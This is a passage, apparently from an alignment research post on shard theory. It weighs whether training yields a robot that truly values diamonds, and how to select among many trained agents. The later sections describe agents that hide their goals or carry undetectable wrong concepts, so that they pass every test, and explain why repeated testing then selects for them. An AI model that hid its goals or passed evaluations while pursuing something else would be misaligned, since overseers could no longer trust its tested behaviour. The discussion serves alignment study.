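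This protects against the rewards happening to strengthen the wrong concept, but not against the robot never learning the human concept, because on shard theory's usual account all the shards draw on the same world model. Even a shard with the right concept has to keep its influence once the robot reflects. The commenter who expected the shards closest to reflection to win out compared the others to an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight. People plan around such urges, and few would conclude that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good. If the strange concept proved most useful for planning, the robot could come to treat the familiar diamond-shard as an urge to plan around.

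The legible shard's resistance also depends on the agent's predictions, because the shard will bid against a plan to make false diamonds only if those predictions show that the material isn't diamond. This hardly matters with a near match. With a late split, the legible shard's bid may be enough to block the plan. If the main shard pursues something with no human counterpart, the two shards may rarely disagree, since one plan can produce that thing in one place and a few diamonds in another. The robot would then make some diamonds and use most of its resources for something else.

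### Choosing among many agents

If values form around concepts that humans have no names for, the most suitable repair is to judge training schedules by their results. Steiner's *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* calls for curriculum experiments in environments such as Atari games and simulated robots. These would fit this approach, because researchers could observe what the agents do without identifying their concepts.

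A commenter on Soares's critique imagined this on a much larger scale. Designers would train a million AIs with different reward functions instead of just one, study how close each seems to come to really valuing diamonds, and use what they learned to design the next batch. They would repeat this several times, also using bananas and chairs in place of diamonds, and try deleting some shards or freezing them while training others. The main product would be knowledge of how to steer values, which they could use to build the diamond agent.

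The commenter also saw the main weakness, which is that the agents that look better might only be better liars. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents have the right concept, 850 have a wrong concept that a test exposes nine times out of ten, and 100 have a wrong concept that no available test exposes. After one test, 21% of the agents that pass have the right concept. After three tests the share is about 33%, and more tests can't raise it above a third, because the 100 pass every time. If the designers then use the survivors' schedules for the next batch, they will be selecting for undetectable wrong concepts as well as for the right one.

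None of those 100 agents has to be lying. An agent may have an unnamed concept that matches "diamond" in every situation the designers can set up, and it would pass for the same reason as an agent with the right concept. Better lie detection would catch agents that hide their goals, but not agents whose goals differ from the intended one only in situations they haven't yet faced.

Designers can test a training schedule by using it to train many agents that start from different random weights. If the agents behave differently in new situations, the schedule doesn't settle what they value, and designers can reject it without knowing any of the concepts involved. Agreement is less informative because it may not hold in situations the designers haven't tested. A population of Langosco's CoinRun agents would have looked consistent until someone moved the coin from its usual place at the end of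 the level.

The commenter who proposed the million agents concluded that the approach depends on reliable interpretability tools. Designers can use those tools to list the features behind each agent's choices and find the ones that successful agents share. They can't yet use them to determine what an unfamiliar feature would favor in a world with far more options. Another suggestion in the same discussion was to test agents with reduced intelligence and speed, under a system that switches them off if they become too capable. This makes testing safer but removes the options that would reveal a late split.
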